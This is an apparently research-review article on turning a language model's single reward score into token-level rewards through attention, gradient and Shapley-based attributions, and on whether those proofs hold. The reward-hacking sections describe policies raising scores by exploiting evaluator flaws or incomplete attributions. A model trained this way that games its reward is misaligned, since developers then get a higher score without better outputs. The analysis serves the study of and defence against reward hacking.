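# Can policies learn to game token-level reward attributions?

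## Sequence scores, token rewards and attributions: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it on language models after training them to predict text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the whole response usually gets a single score at the end. Researchers have proposed many ways to split that score into a reward for each token. Some of these methods use feature attribution, a set of techniques for working out which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. Training can already raise a single score without improving the text, and a rule for splitting the score may create more ways for this to happen.

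### One response through training

When asked to summarise a news article, the policy, which is the language model being trained, generates a response one token at a time until it emits a stop token. At each step, the state is the request plus the text so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives response lengths from about 500 tokens for school-level problems to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics.

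A second network, the reward model, then reads the finished summary and returns a number that stands in for human judgement. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the preferred response tends to score higher. Under the usual formula, a one-point gap means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as a reward that is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the reward model's score. Many pipelines also subtract a small penalty at each token to limit drift from the starting model, but this penalty carries no information about how to raise the score. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often replaces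 the reward model and returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Either way, the policy gets a sequence-level score, which is one number for a complete response.

The update has to turn that number into changes in the probability of individual tokens, and this takes two definitions. The *return* at token t is the sum of the rewards from that token onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

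The discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later; at γ = 1 it has no effect. The *advantage* compares two expectations:

Aₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the return the policy can expect on average from the text so far, and Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the same expectation once token aₜ has joined it. A token with a positive advantage made a good outcome more likely. The *policy gradient*, the rule behind most of these training methods, moves the policy's parameters in the direction

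Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the token it chose. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size says how strongly.

The true advantages are unknown, and estimating them means working out which tokens were responsible for the score, which is the *credit assignment* problem. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains another network to estimate V at every token. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate when the only reward comes at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources because it drops the extra network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's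 average score from each response's score, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that response.

Suppose the group has eight answers and two are correct. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 leaves 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Every token of a correct answer then gets 1.73, whether it is part of the decisive line of algebra or the filler before it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that this must happen. All rewards before the last token are zero and γ is 1, so the return is the same at every position. The group average is also the same at every position, so the difference between them is too.

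Uniform credit is noisy, but it does not favour any particular kind of token. If a filler phrase appears as often in wrong answers as in right ones, some samples raise its probability and others lower it, and over many samples these changes roughly cancel. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. The noise becomes a serious problem when thousands of tokens share one reward, which has prompted new credit-assignment methods for language models. Zhang counts 56 of them between January 2024 and July 2026.

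*OPPO* (2026) starts from an ideal in which each token's credit is the change it made to the expected reward. If the policy had a 25% chance of solving the problem before a certain step and a 90% chance after it, the tokens of that step share 0.65. If 25% was also the chance at the start, the changes over a complete correct answer add up to 0.75, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting expectation of 0.25. The total credit is therefore fixed, and the problem is how to distribute it over the tokens. Any practical method has to guess at that distribution. A guess can remove a lot of noise, but it can also be wrong in the same direction every time, and such errors do not cancel over many samples.

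### Feature attribution and its three families

A feature attribution gives each part of a network's input a number representing how much it contributed to a given output number. Researchers developed the techniques to explain predictions to people. Applied to a reward model, an attribution gives one number per response token, the same format as a token-level reward. A reward computed this way is an *attribution-based reward*. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) groups the techniques by whether they use the network's internals (chiefly attention weights), its gradients, or its response to perturbed inputs.

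Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, rebuilds a token's representation from a weighted average over the tokens available to it. These attention weights are positive and sum to one. Chan and colleagues take the weights in the reward model's last layer and treat them as each token's share of the score. The network computes these weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

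Gradient methods ask how much the output would change if a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, moved slightly. The simplest version reports that sensitivity as it stands. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies it by the embedding. Integrated Gradients is more careful: it averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x, and credits feature i with

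(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where f is the network's output. In practice this takes some 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, where the simple versions need one.

Removal methods replace a token with a neutral *null token*, score the text again and record the drop. Removing one token at a time misjudges tokens whose effects depend on each other. If either of two tokens is enough to earn the score, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. If both are needed, removing either one loses the whole score, so each gets full credit. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, handle both cases. They credit each token with the average change in score when it is added to the text, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of tokens, which means more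 than a million scores for a 20-token text, so practical methods sample subsets or treat groups of tokens as units.

These methods can differ widely even on a simple reward model, such as one that gives 1 when a text contains both words of the phrase "not bad" and 0 otherwise. This model can be written as f = x₁x₂, a function that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong.

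| Method | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing one word at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values, starting from a blank | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a blank | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from "not" alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An attribution is *complete* when its numbers add up to the score, or to the score minus the baseline's score. The literature on Shapley values calls this efficiency. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are always complete. Gradient × input is complete only if the network is linear, and removing one word at a time generally isn't complete. Attention has no row in the table because the weights depend on how a network computes its function, and two different patterns of attention can lead to the same output. Multiplying the weights by the score still gives token rewards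 that sum correctly, but this follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that the weights measure contribution. On text classifiers, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that methods using attention alone did notably worse than gradient and removal methods, and that raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with a Shapley-based measure of how tokens interact.

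The last two rows of the table are both complete but split the same total of 1 differently, because completeness fixes only the sum. Attribution methods also disagree outside toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A developer can therefore easily check the sum of a set of token rewards, but there is no agreed answer against which to check the split.

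### What goes wrong with a single score

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list familiar cases from language models, including answers that grow longer because reward models tend to score length highly and answers that agree with whatever the user seems to believe. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only behaviour that raises the measured reward while lowering the true one. The broader definition is more useful here because a hack can also leave quality unchanged. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a prompt change raised an automatic judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying words that the judge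 scored highly, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They found that as training raised the score from a smaller reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on data. They measure optimisation by how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and find that the distance it can usefully move grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Doubling that distance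 requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

A policy can learn to exploit an evaluator's weakness without knowing that it is doing so. Wahi notes that the optimiser need not represent the weakness, because keeping the outputs that score well is enough to concentrate probability on those that exploit it. "Gaming" a reward here means behaviour that training selects, and implies no intent.

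### What splitting could add

Policies can hack sequence-level scores, and an attribution-based reward built on the same reward model inherits any flaws in that model's score. Splitting the score across tokens may add further problems, depending on what a policy could do with token rewards and what it can influence to do it.

A policy could game an incomplete attribution by raising the total token reward without changing the reward model's score. Suppose the imaginary reward model above gave its point only when three words appeared together, instead of two. Removing any one of them would lower the score from 1 to 0, so each word would get 1, and the token rewards would sum to 3 for a text that still scores 1. A policy trained on that sum would get more reward by making more words jointly necessary for the score, whatever the effect on the text. With a complete attribution, the policy could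 inflate the total only by exploiting errors in the reward model itself.

The other possibility is to move credit between tokens without changing the total. Several methods keep the total fixed. Chan and colleagues use a mixture of attention-weighted and final reward whose sum over the response stays constant, and *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reweights the advantages of individual tokens but keeps their mean equal to the advantage of the whole response. Suppose a stock phrase draws 40% of the reward model's attention but has no effect on the score. The response gets no extra reward, so this is not reward hacking in the strict sense. But if the response scores highly, training may reinforce the phrase more strongly than the reasoning that produced the score. Whether that changes the policy's behaviour in the long run depends on how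 the algorithm turns token rewards into advantages.

Every policy has some influence over the attribution because it writes the text. If the network that computes the attribution stays frozen, as the reward model does for Chan and colleagues, the policy can move credit only by writing text for which that network computes a different attribution.

In some methods, the policy can affect attributions in a second way, by changing the parameters of the network that computes them. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses gradients of the policy itself to measure how sensitive the final answer is to each earlier token, and scales each token's advantage accordingly. Every policy update therefore also changes the network that assigns credit. *GRAIL* treats the token weights as constants within each update, so training does not directly push the parameters towards more favourable token weights, but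 the next round of token weights still comes from the updated network. A reward model that developers retrain along the way is an intermediate case. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that keeps training the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, so the policy affects the reward model's parameters through the examples it supplies.

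## How an attribution becomes a token-level reward

Since 2024, researchers have built several training methods on a frozen reward model or judge. Each method computes a raw number for every token, turns those numbers into shares or weights, and passes the result to a training algorithm such as PPO or GRPO. The later steps matter as much as the attribution because they determine whether a token that lowered the score can get a negative reward and whether the token rewards add up to the score.

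### Attention weights as shares

The cheapest method is Attention Based Credit (ABC), the attention-based split from Chan and colleagues. It takes the last layer's weights at the final token, where the reward model computes its score, and averages them over the layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). It then discards the weights on the request and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If αₜ is the resulting share of token t and r is the score of the whole response, the token's reward is

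rₜ = β αₜ r + (1 − β) r [t = T]

where the square bracket equals 1 at the last token, T, and 0 everywhere else. Setting β to 0 gives back the single reward at the end, and setting it to 1 pays out the whole score through attention. The rewards add up to r for any β.

Attention weights cannot be negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. Suppose a summary scores 2 and contains one false sentence. With β at 1, each word of that sentence still earns a positive reward, though the sentence's share may be small.

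Chan and colleagues use the last layer because it is closest to the prediction. But by then the earlier layers have already moved information between positions, so a full stop may carry the content of the sentence before it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" and the story "powerful and moving". ABC gives a large share of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to the words earlier in the sentence.

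### A Shapley calculation by hand

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the Shapley calculation with the text "I like apples", which an imaginary reward model scores at 2.1. A mask replaces each missing word.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
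| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

Three words can be added in six orders, and the next table gives each word's contribution in each order. For example, if "apples" is added first and "I" second, "I" raises the score from 1.2 to 1.3, so it contributes 0.1.

| Order of arrival | I | like | apples | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, like, apples | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| I, apples, like | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
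| like, I, apples | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| like, apples, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| apples, I, like | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| apples, like, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.317** | **0.617** | **1.167** | **2.1** |

Every row goes from 0 to 2.1, so every row sums to 2.1, and the averages must also sum to 2.1. This is why Shapley values are always complete. Two intermediate lines in the paper's appendix use scores that differ from its table (0.6 − 0.2 where the table gives 1.3 − 1.2, and 1.0 − 0.7 where it gives 2.1 − 1.7), but the appendix's final values are still correct, up to rounding.

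### What a softmax does to the values

The Shapley values in the example could serve as rewards as they stand. Koo and colleagues instead pass them through a softmax, which raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. They do the same with scores from LIME, an older technique that masks random parts of the text and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, with one coefficient per token. With φ standing for the token values from either technique, the reward is

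rₜ = w₁ softmax(φ)ₜ r + w₂ r [t = T], with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The total therefore stays at r, as in ABC, but the split changes. In the apples example, the shares are 21%, 29% and 50%. With w₁ = 1, multiplying them by 2.1 gives rewards of 0.448, 0.604 and 1.048 instead of 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167.

The change is small for three words but large for long responses. If one token in a 200-token response has a Shapley value of 2 and the others have 0, that token accounts for the entire score, but the softmax gives it only e² / (e² + 199), or about 3.6%, of the reward. The 199 tokens that contributed nothing share the other 96.4%, so the rewards are close to uniform.

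The softmax also removes signs. A token with a negative Shapley value still gets a positive share, so it earns a positive reward whenever the response scores above zero. When the response scores below zero, the token that helped most takes the largest penalty because it has the largest share. Scores below zero are common because the usual formula for training on pairs of responses fixes only the differences between scores, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one of the reward models used to train policies gave the responses of an untuned Llama-3.1-8B an average score of −28.06.

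Koo and colleagues choose the weights w₁ and w₂ by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of computation. A statistical model predicts how well untried weights will do, and the search uses those predictions to pick the next ones to test. Each of the 25 trials trains the policy with PPO on 80 samples and then measures its average reward on held-out prompts. The first five trials are spread evenly over the range of possible weights, and the statistical model guides the other 20. The search can also mix several attributions, giving separate weights to SHAP (a method of estimating Shapley values), LIME and the reward model's attention. A full training run then uses the best weights.

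The reward in those trials comes from the same reward model that supplies the attributions. The search therefore selects the split that lets a policy raise that model's score fastest, whether the policy does so by writing better text or by exploiting the model's errors.

### Keeping the signs

Cao and colleagues use the Shapley values themselves as rewards, in a method they call SCAR. They divide the response into N units, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. To score a subset of units, they leave those units in place and fill the positions of the others with blank spaces. The Shapley value of a unit then becomes a reward at the token that completes it:

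rₜ = α SVᵤ [t ends unit u] + (1 − α) r [t = T]

Here SVᵤ is the unit's Shapley value, and α has the same role as β in ABC. Cao and colleagues set α to 1 for summarisation and 0.8 for their other two tasks. Earlier tokens in a unit get no reward of their own, but the unit's reward still counts towards their return.

In the film review, each word in "disturbing to sit through" gets a negative reward, and "moving" gets +4.0. A policy trained this way can learn that one phrase hurt an otherwise successful response. The token rewards still sum to r, which is why Cao and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the same.

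The fixed total depends on the convention that an entirely blank response scores 0. A real reward model might give blank text some other score, b. Each unit comes first in 1/N of the orders, so the convention adds b/N to every unit's credit, whatever the unit contains. If the reward model gives blank text −5 and the response has ten phrases, every phrase's credit is half a point lower. The reward model must also score texts with many blanks, which were rare in its training data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit rule-based checkers that look only at the final answer, because such a checker cannot usefully score a partial solution.

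Both teams cut the cost with Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The calculation takes apart only the group that contains the token in question, and adds or removes every other group as a block. The number of scores then grows only with the square of the number of units. Koo and colleagues state that Owen values provably give the same answer as Shapley values, but their own example shows that this isn't so in general. If "I" and "like" form a group, only the four orders that keep them together count:

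| Grouping | I | like | apples | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley) | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 | 2.1 |
| "I like" as a group | 0.300 | 0.600 | 1.200 | 2.1 |
| "like apples" as a group | 0.350 | 0.600 | 1.150 | 2.1 |

All three rows are complete. The differences are small here, but they mean that the credit depends partly on how a program groups the words.

Even with Owen values, scoring every token separately is slow. Cao and colleagues trained a policy of one billion parameters on a summarisation task with responses of about 50 tokens. Running 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units, and 7 with phrases found by a grammatical parser. Phrases reduce computation by lowering N, but all the words in a phrase then depend on a single value.

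### Gradients of a step score

Gradients avoid the repeated scoring. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, apply them to a process reward model (PRM), a reward model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning. They call the method P2T, for "process to token". It begins with a token's influence, the drop in the score R when a null token replaces it:

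Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀)

E is the list of token embeddings, eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and e₀ is the embedding of the null token. Computed directly, this takes one run of the PRM per token. P2T approximates it with

Iᵢ ≈ ∇R(eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e₀)

where ∇R(eᵢ) is the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding. One forward and one backward pass through the PRM give the gradients for all the tokens together. The approximation is exact if the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, and swapping one word for another is a large enough change that it often won't. As the null token, Wu and colleagues use the PRM's padding token, which almost never occurs inside a response and so says little about quality.

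P2T then converts the influences into weights within each step and adds a bonus to the step's score:

wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|

Rᵢ = Rₛ + η wᵢ Rₛ

Rₛ is the PRM's score for the step and η is 0.5 by default. Suppose a step scores 0.8 and one of its tokens has 30% of the total influence. That token gets 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.92, while a token with no influence gets 0.8. No token can get more than one and a half times the step's score, which limits how much noise in the attribution can change a token's reward.

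The absolute values in wᵢ discard the sign, so a token that lowered a good step's score gets the same bonus as one that raised it by the same amount. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the sign, but it trained slightly worse, possibly because positive and negative terms within a step don't balance. Each token's influence is also measured only on the score of its own step. If a mistake in step two does no visible harm until step five, this term doesn't penalize the tokens in step two for it.

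The total is not fixed either. Every token gets the full step score plus a bonus, so a step of n tokens pays out (n + η)Rₛ. Wu and colleagues never sum these rewards into a return, however. They add each one to the token's GRPO advantage:

Ãᵢ = A + α Rᵢ, with α = 1 by default

No group average is subtracted from the second term, so it can reverse the direction of training. In the earlier example of eight answers with two correct, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong answer contains the step above, the step's most influential token ends up with −0.58 + 0.92 = 0.34, and training makes that token more likely. This is useful if the step is sound, but if the PRM mistakenly gives a flawed step a high score, the policy is rewarded for that step even though the answer is wrong.

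### Gradients of a judge's verdict

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often use a language model as a judge. The judge checks a response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached, and answers true or false for each one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, extract token rewards from that verdict. Their judge is a frozen copy of the policy as it was before training. For every criterion that the judge marks as met, the method computes

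bₜ = ∇ log p(verdict) · eₜ

where p(verdict) is the probability that the judge gave to its answer and the gradient is with respect to the token's embedding eₜ. This is gradient × input from the previous section. It resembles P2T's influence with a vector of zeros as the null token. A softmax turns the values into shares, and each share is multiplied by the points for that criterion:

rₜ = softmax(b/τ)ₜ × points

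The temperature τ controls how sharply the shares differ. With several criteria, Zhang and colleagues add up the results and divide by the total positive points on the rubric, so the token rewards sum to the response's rubric score. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. If the judge finds such a fault, the tokens that pushed it most towards that verdict get the largest penalties, so the softmax doesn't reverse the order as it can in Koo and colleagues' formula. But all tokens get the same sign within a single criterion.

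The shares become nearly equal as the judge becomes more confident, because the gradient of a log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks every bₜ as p approaches 1. Suppose that b is 2.5 for one token and 0 for the rest when p is 0.5. At a temperature of 1, that token's share is about 12 times any other token's. With the same underlying sensitivity at p = 0.99, its b falls to 0.05 and its share is only about 1.05 times any other token's. This doesn't happen in P2T, which divides each influence by the sum of all the influences, so a common factor cancels.

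Zhang and colleagues then convert the rewards into returns and adapt GRPO to them. A token's advantage is its return minus the average return over all positions in all the group's responses, divided by the standard deviation. The advantage therefore depends on the token's position. Suppose a group of four-token responses all score 1, with the credit spread evenly. Ordinary GRPO would give every token an advantage of 0, because the responses have equal scores. Under the adapted version, the returns at the four positions are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training reinforces the early tokens and suppresses the late ones, although the judge gave them equal credit. The methods that feed their rewards to PPO avoid this to the extent that PPO's second network is accurate, because it subtracts the return expected at each position.

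For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues replace the judge with a reward model that scores the whole solution, and take the gradient of that score. They also add the full score at the last token, so the token rewards no longer sum to the score.

### Reweighting the advantage

Hu and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and adjust only how strongly it affects the training update at each token. Their method, Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), estimates how the score would change if training made a token more likely and its alternatives therefore less likely, whereas P2T and *Grad2Reward* estimate how much the token mattered to the score of the finished text.

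It starts from the gradient of the reward model's score at each token's embedding. Multiplying that gradient by the embedding of any other token b in the vocabulary gives v(b), a linear estimate of how the score depends on having b in that position. This works only if the policy and the reward model divide text into the same tokens. Subtracting the average of v over the policy's own probabilities p gives C(b), which is positive for tokens that look better than what the policy would write on average. The credit of the chosen token a is

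d = [p(a) C(a) − Σ_b p(b)² C(b)] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation that GRPO uses for the group, with a lower limit to keep it from becoming too small. The formula is the inner product of two directions in the space of logits, the raw numbers that a policy turns into probabilities. One direction raises the reward model's score and the other makes the chosen token more likely. A positive d means that they broadly agree.

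A case with only two possible tokens shows how credit depends on the policy's probabilities. If the chosen token has probability p and looks better than the alternative by Δ, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p)²Δ/σ. At p = 0.5 the credit is 0.25Δ/σ, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.0002Δ/σ. A token that the policy was almost certain to write gets hardly any credit, however much the reward model's score depends on it. The credit also shifts as training changes the policy's probabilities, even though the reward model stays frozen.

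DATC turns the credits into weights, again with a softmax, and multiplies the response's advantage A by them:

wₜ = T softmax(A d/τ)ₜ

Ãₜ = A wₜ

Here T is the number of tokens, so the weights average 1 and the mean advantage stays at A. The weights are also always positive, so a positive advantage reinforces every token in the response and a negative one suppresses every token. Hu and colleagues standardise the credits within each response and raise the temperature until all the weights lie between ¼ and 4. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, token advantages can then range from about −0.15 to −2.32. Unlike P2T, DATC cannot make any of them positive. Tokens that end the response or consist only of white space keep a weight of exactly 1, which stops credit from collecting there.

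In one example, a response names Google as the answer to a riddle with too few clues. The response has an advantage of −2.25, and DATC suppresses the word "Google" more strongly than the words around it.

The weights are the exact solution to a trade-off between the predicted rise in the reward model's score and the distance from equal weights. The prediction treats the score as linear and each position's logits as independent. In a real network the logits aren't independent, because all positions share the same parameters. Within the limits of these approximations, DATC directs each update towards the tokens where it should raise the score most, whether the predicted rise reflects better text or a flaw in the reward model.

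The table compares the six methods at their default settings.

| Method | What it takes from the frozen model | Can a token's sign differ from the response's? | Is the total fixed? | How it enters training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Attention weights in the last layer | No | Yes, at the score | As a reward, with PPO | Almost none |
| Koo and colleagues | Scores of masked texts (SHAP or LIME) | No, the softmax removes signs | Yes, at the score | As a reward, with PPO | Scores grow with the square of the length, plus 25 trial runs |
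| SCAR | Scores of texts with blanks | Yes | Yes, at the score | As a reward, with PPO | Per 1,000 steps, 48 GPU hours for tokens or 7 for phrases |
| P2T | Gradient of a step's score | Yes, but only through the step's score | No | Added to the GRPO advantage | One forward and one backward pass |
| *Grad2Reward* | Gradient of a judge's verdict | Only through criteria with negative points | Yes, at the rubric score | As a reward, which a modified GRPO turns into returns | One backward pass per criterion met |
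| DATC | Gradient of the score, combined with the policy's probabilities | No | Yes, the mean advantage is fixed | As a weight on the GRPO advantage | 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time |

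## When splitting a reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Chan and colleagues, Koo and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues each offer a proof that their token rewards leave the best policy unchanged. If the proofs hold, the policy that earns the most under the token rewards also earns the highest sequence-level score. All three cite a 1999 theorem about *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to speed up learning.

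### The shaping theorem

Extra rewards can change what a policy learns. If an agent earns a bonus for entering some area and loses nothing by leaving, it can earn the bonus repeatedly by going in and out. Early users of shaping soon ran into this problem, as Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids it. They start from a *potential* Φ, which is any fixed function that assigns a number to each state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

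F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, F subtracts as much reward for leaving a high-potential area as it added for entering. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever the potential. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy rank best unless more is known about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to characterise all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

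Shaping can still change how learning proceeds. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several algorithms, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good the potential is.

Text generation always ends, and this adds a condition. Grześ sums the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. The potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

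shaped return = original return + γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the policy does, so it can't affect the choice between policies. The potential of the last state, Φ(s_N), does depend on what the policy did, so it has to be zero. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ at 1, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000 and 110, so shaping favors the end state with the lower original reward. For a language model, every complete response is a different end state, and a potential that isn't zero at the end could reorder all of them.

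### Attributions of a finished response

For ABC, the attention-based method, Chan and colleagues propose the potential

Φ(sₜ) = r (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ)

which is the score multiplied by the attention shares of the tokens written so far. The difference between two successive values is αₜ r, the token's credit. But r is the score of the finished response, and the shares come from the reward model's reading of the finished response. Suppose a policy has written "The film was". If it goes on to a review that scores 2, with 30% of the attention on those three words, their potential is 0.6. If it goes on to a review that scores −1, with 10% of the attention on them, their potential is −0.1. A function of the state would give one number for the same text.

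Chan and colleagues write r as the score of the response the policy would complete from the current text. A policy that always picks its most likely token has only one such response, so the formula gives one number per state. They suggest averaging over the possible responses when the policy samples its tokens. However, the rewards ABC gives in training come from the one response the policy wrote, not from an average.

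The proposed potential also breaks Grześ's condition, because the shares sum to 1 and the potential therefore ends at r instead of zero. The proof covers a version of ABC that adds the credit on top of the ordinary score, which gives a response a total of 2r. Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order but halves the relative weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the best policy under the score and penalty together can change. The version from the previous section, which mixes the two rewards, keeps the total at r and avoids this.

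Koo and colleagues claim more generally that every additive attribution method yields a potential, namely the running sum of the token attributions, again computed on the complete text. This fails for the imaginary reward model that gives 1 for "not bad", because the running sum of Shapley values after "not" depends on the next word. It is ½ if the next word is "bad" and 0 if it is "good". Their proof also leaves out the softmax that the method applies to the attributions before using them.

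### Equal totals

Cao and colleagues also begin their proof with potentials, but the calculation in their appendix is a different argument that doesn't depend on them. They add up SCAR's token rewards over a whole response:

Σₜ rₜ = α Σᵤ SVᵤ + (1 − α) r = α r + (1 − α) r = r

The Shapley values sum to r, so every response keeps the same total reward. Every policy therefore keeps the same expected total reward, and the ranking of policies, including which one is best, does not change. The drift penalty also keeps its relative weight.

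The same argument works for ABC and for Koo and colleagues' method, because both split r into shares that sum to 1. It also covers the case where ABC distributes the whole score through attention, which Chan and colleagues' proof excludes. Koo and colleagues' guarantee depends on the softmax, because LIME's coefficients come from a fitted approximation and need not add up to the score. The softmax converts them into shares that always sum to 1.

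This is consistent with the 1999 result that other changes to the reward can be unsafe, because that result covers rewards that depend on a single step, whereas an attribution depends on the whole response. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on an earlier framework for rewards that can depend on the whole response, in which two reward schemes with the same expected returns have the same best policies.

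### Score differences between prefixes

RED, short for reward redistribution, is Li and colleagues' own method. It scores the text after every token and credits each token with the change:

rₜ = R(text up to token t) − R(text up to token t − 1)

The reward model reads from left to right, so one pass gives a score at every position. If the model gives a text that stops early the same score as the full text with the remaining words masked, RED's credits for "I like apples" are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. These match the first row of the earlier table of orders, where the words are added in their written order.

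The score of a prefix is a true potential here because it depends only on the text so far. It also satisfies Grześ's condition, which Li and colleagues don't discuss. The last token's credit is the score of the finished response minus Φ, the score of the text just before that token. This equals the ordinary final reward plus a shaping reward of 0 − Φ, with the finished response given a potential of zero. The credits add up to the response's score minus the score of the request alone, and the request's score is the same for every response to it.

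Li and colleagues also prove that shaping rewards with a potential Φ leaves every true advantage unchanged. Shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. Reward models learn from complete responses, so they may score unfinished text badly. Using those scores as the potential can't change the best policy, though it may slow down learning.

### The total and the update

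Equal totals give a weaker guarantee than a true potential. They preserve the value of each complete response, but the training algorithm uses the return from each token onward. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, which helps explain the difference. The theorem assumes that each token has a true reward, possibly unknown, that depends only on the token and the text before it. If the response's score is the sum of these rewards, discounted or not, the score alone is enough to estimate the policy gradient without bias.

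The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. If training makes one token more likely, it makes others less likely by the same amount. Any quantity that was already settled before the choice therefore has no effect on the average update:

Σₐ π(a | s) c(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = c(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = c(s) ∇ 1 = 0

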